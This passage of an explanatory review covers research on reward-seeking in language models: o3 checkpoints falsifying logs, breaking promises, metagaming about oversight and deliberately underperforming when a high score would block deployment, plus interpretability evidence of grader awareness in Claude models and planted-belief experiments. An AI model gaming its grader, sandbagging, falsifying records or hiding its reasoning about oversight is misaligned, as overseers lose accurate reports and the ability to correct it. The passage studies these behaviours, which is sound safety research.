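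The documents never mentioned tampering with tests, which has nothing to do with list comprehensions. A model that had learned only a collection of tricks should not become more likely to follow a grader's coding preferences. Yudelson and Ivanov concluded that their own versions of these two models learned mostly tricks and only a weak drive to seek reward. The training runs were different, so both conclusions may be correct. Running the contrastive test on Yudelson and Ivanov's models would help show whether they are.

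### The released o3

OpenAI gave o3 safety training before releasing it. On a version of the log-falsification task, OpenAI reports that misaligned actions fell from 95.2% at the late checkpoint to 0.7% in the released model. *Metagaming*, which means reasoning about feedback or oversight that exists outside the task's story, fell from 54.9% to 2.7%.

Other tests showed less improvement. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a quiz where a high score would have unwelcome consequences for the model, such as blocking its deployment, deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

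Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell whether the model stopped falsifying logs for good reasons or learned not to write down its reasoning about oversight. The contrastive test could help, but Højmark and colleagues applied it only to o3 checkpoints without safety training. If the released model keeps honest records because it expects graders to reward them, documents saying that graders reward falsified ones should bring back much of the falsification. If it has come to care about honest records, the documents should have little effect.

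### Signs of grader awareness inside Claude

Anthropic has looked for related evidence in its models' internal activity. Its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes a tool that translates this activity into text. Researchers applied the tool to 50 randomly chosen tokens from each coding episode in training and looked for signs that the model was thinking about a grader.

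Such signs appeared mainly in environments where the grader was another model at high risk of being exploited. Usually the translations showed only a passive belief that someone would grade the work, but some showed the model planning how to satisfy the grader. The model's own text hardly ever mentioned this. Both kinds of awareness became more common during training. The translations can be wrong, but a separate measure of the model's internal activity broadly agreed with them.

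To test whether the model acts on its awareness of a grader, the researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to graders. The model then flagged fewer minor decisions as judgement calls, drew less attention to its own good conduct, and declared less often that it had followed instructions. Its reward also fell. This suggests that thoughts about the grader partly caused habits that the grader rewarded.

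These habits are superficial, and Anthropic saw no serious increase in misaligned behaviour when it suppressed the patterns. Grader awareness was also low in transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of the model. When researchers made training prompts look more like real use, the habits became less common but grader awareness fell only modestly, so something other than grader awareness must contribute to the habits. The whole analysis used a different version of the model from the one Anthropic released.

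Højmark and colleagues cite a similar finding for Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of its internal activity detected grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

### What a grader gap leaves open

A grader gap doesn't show why a model follows its grader. Mallen's reward-seekers and schemers would both follow the grader while it has power over them, and Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. Telling the two apart would require another comparison, perhaps using documents that disagree about whether a high score protects the model from retraining.

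The beliefs are also artificial, and planting them changes the model in other ways. Before fine-tuning on the documents, the three versions of gpt-oss-120b sided with their own authority 67% to 72% of the time in a separate test. Afterwards they did so 37% to 46% of the time, though they still clearly favoured it. Tests run after this fine-tuning may therefore understate how strongly a model favours an authority.

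Small differences in how convincing or appealing the documents are could also make a model favour one authority. These differences would matter less when comparing checkpoints that learned from the same documents. A low gap in a new model is hard to trust, because the researchers had to adjust their documents and training extensively before the method worked, and models often failed to use the planted beliefs in complex tasks. More capable models might recognise the planted beliefs and hide how they would otherwise act. The evidence of an increase during training also comes from a single run.

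Even so, the method gives information that neither the reward function nor ordinary behaviour provides. Reading o3's scoring code would show what earned reward, and watching the late checkpoint break its promise would show that it was willing to, but neither would show that it would almost always keep the promise if it thought the grader wanted honesty. Langosco and colleagues separated two goals by moving the coin in CoinRun, and Højmark and colleagues did something similar by changing only what the model believed would be rewarded. This also eases the problem McGregor and colleagues identified, that many combinations of beliefs and goals explain the same behaviour. If researchers set the beliefs themselves, a difference in behaviour is better evidence about the goals, provided that fine-tuning doesn't change those goals.

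### A science of motivations

Some alignment researchers want to combine experiments like these with evidence from inside models to build what they call a science of model intentions. They distinguish a model's *intentions*, what it pursues in a particular episode, from its *motivational structure*, the more lasting drives, values and priorities behind them. In their view, most research on language models' characters only records what models do on a fixed set of prompts. Interventions can create situations where rival explanations predict different behaviour, and internal evidence may reveal different motives behind identical behaviour.

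Their first proposed project is *inverse constitution learning*. A constitution here is a document where a developer sets out a model's values and which take priority. The researchers would try to reconstruct the constitution a model follows in practice from its behaviour, explanations and internal activity. They particularly want to recover the order of priorities. For example, they might find that avoiding harm overrides being helpful, and then predict the point at which it does.

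The name comes from inverse reinforcement learning. The same ambiguity is likely to recur, since many constitutions could fit a model's past behaviour. The researchers therefore want accounts that correctly predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. They also suspect that ordinary words like "drive" and "value" may not be enough to give an accurate account, just as no list of habits fully captures an author's style.

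The o3 experiments provide part of such an account. When the grader favoured a finished task but the developers demanded honesty, the late checkpoint usually did what the grader favoured. A fuller account would also have to predict what the checkpoint does when it believes that nobody will grade the task, which neither set of documents covered.
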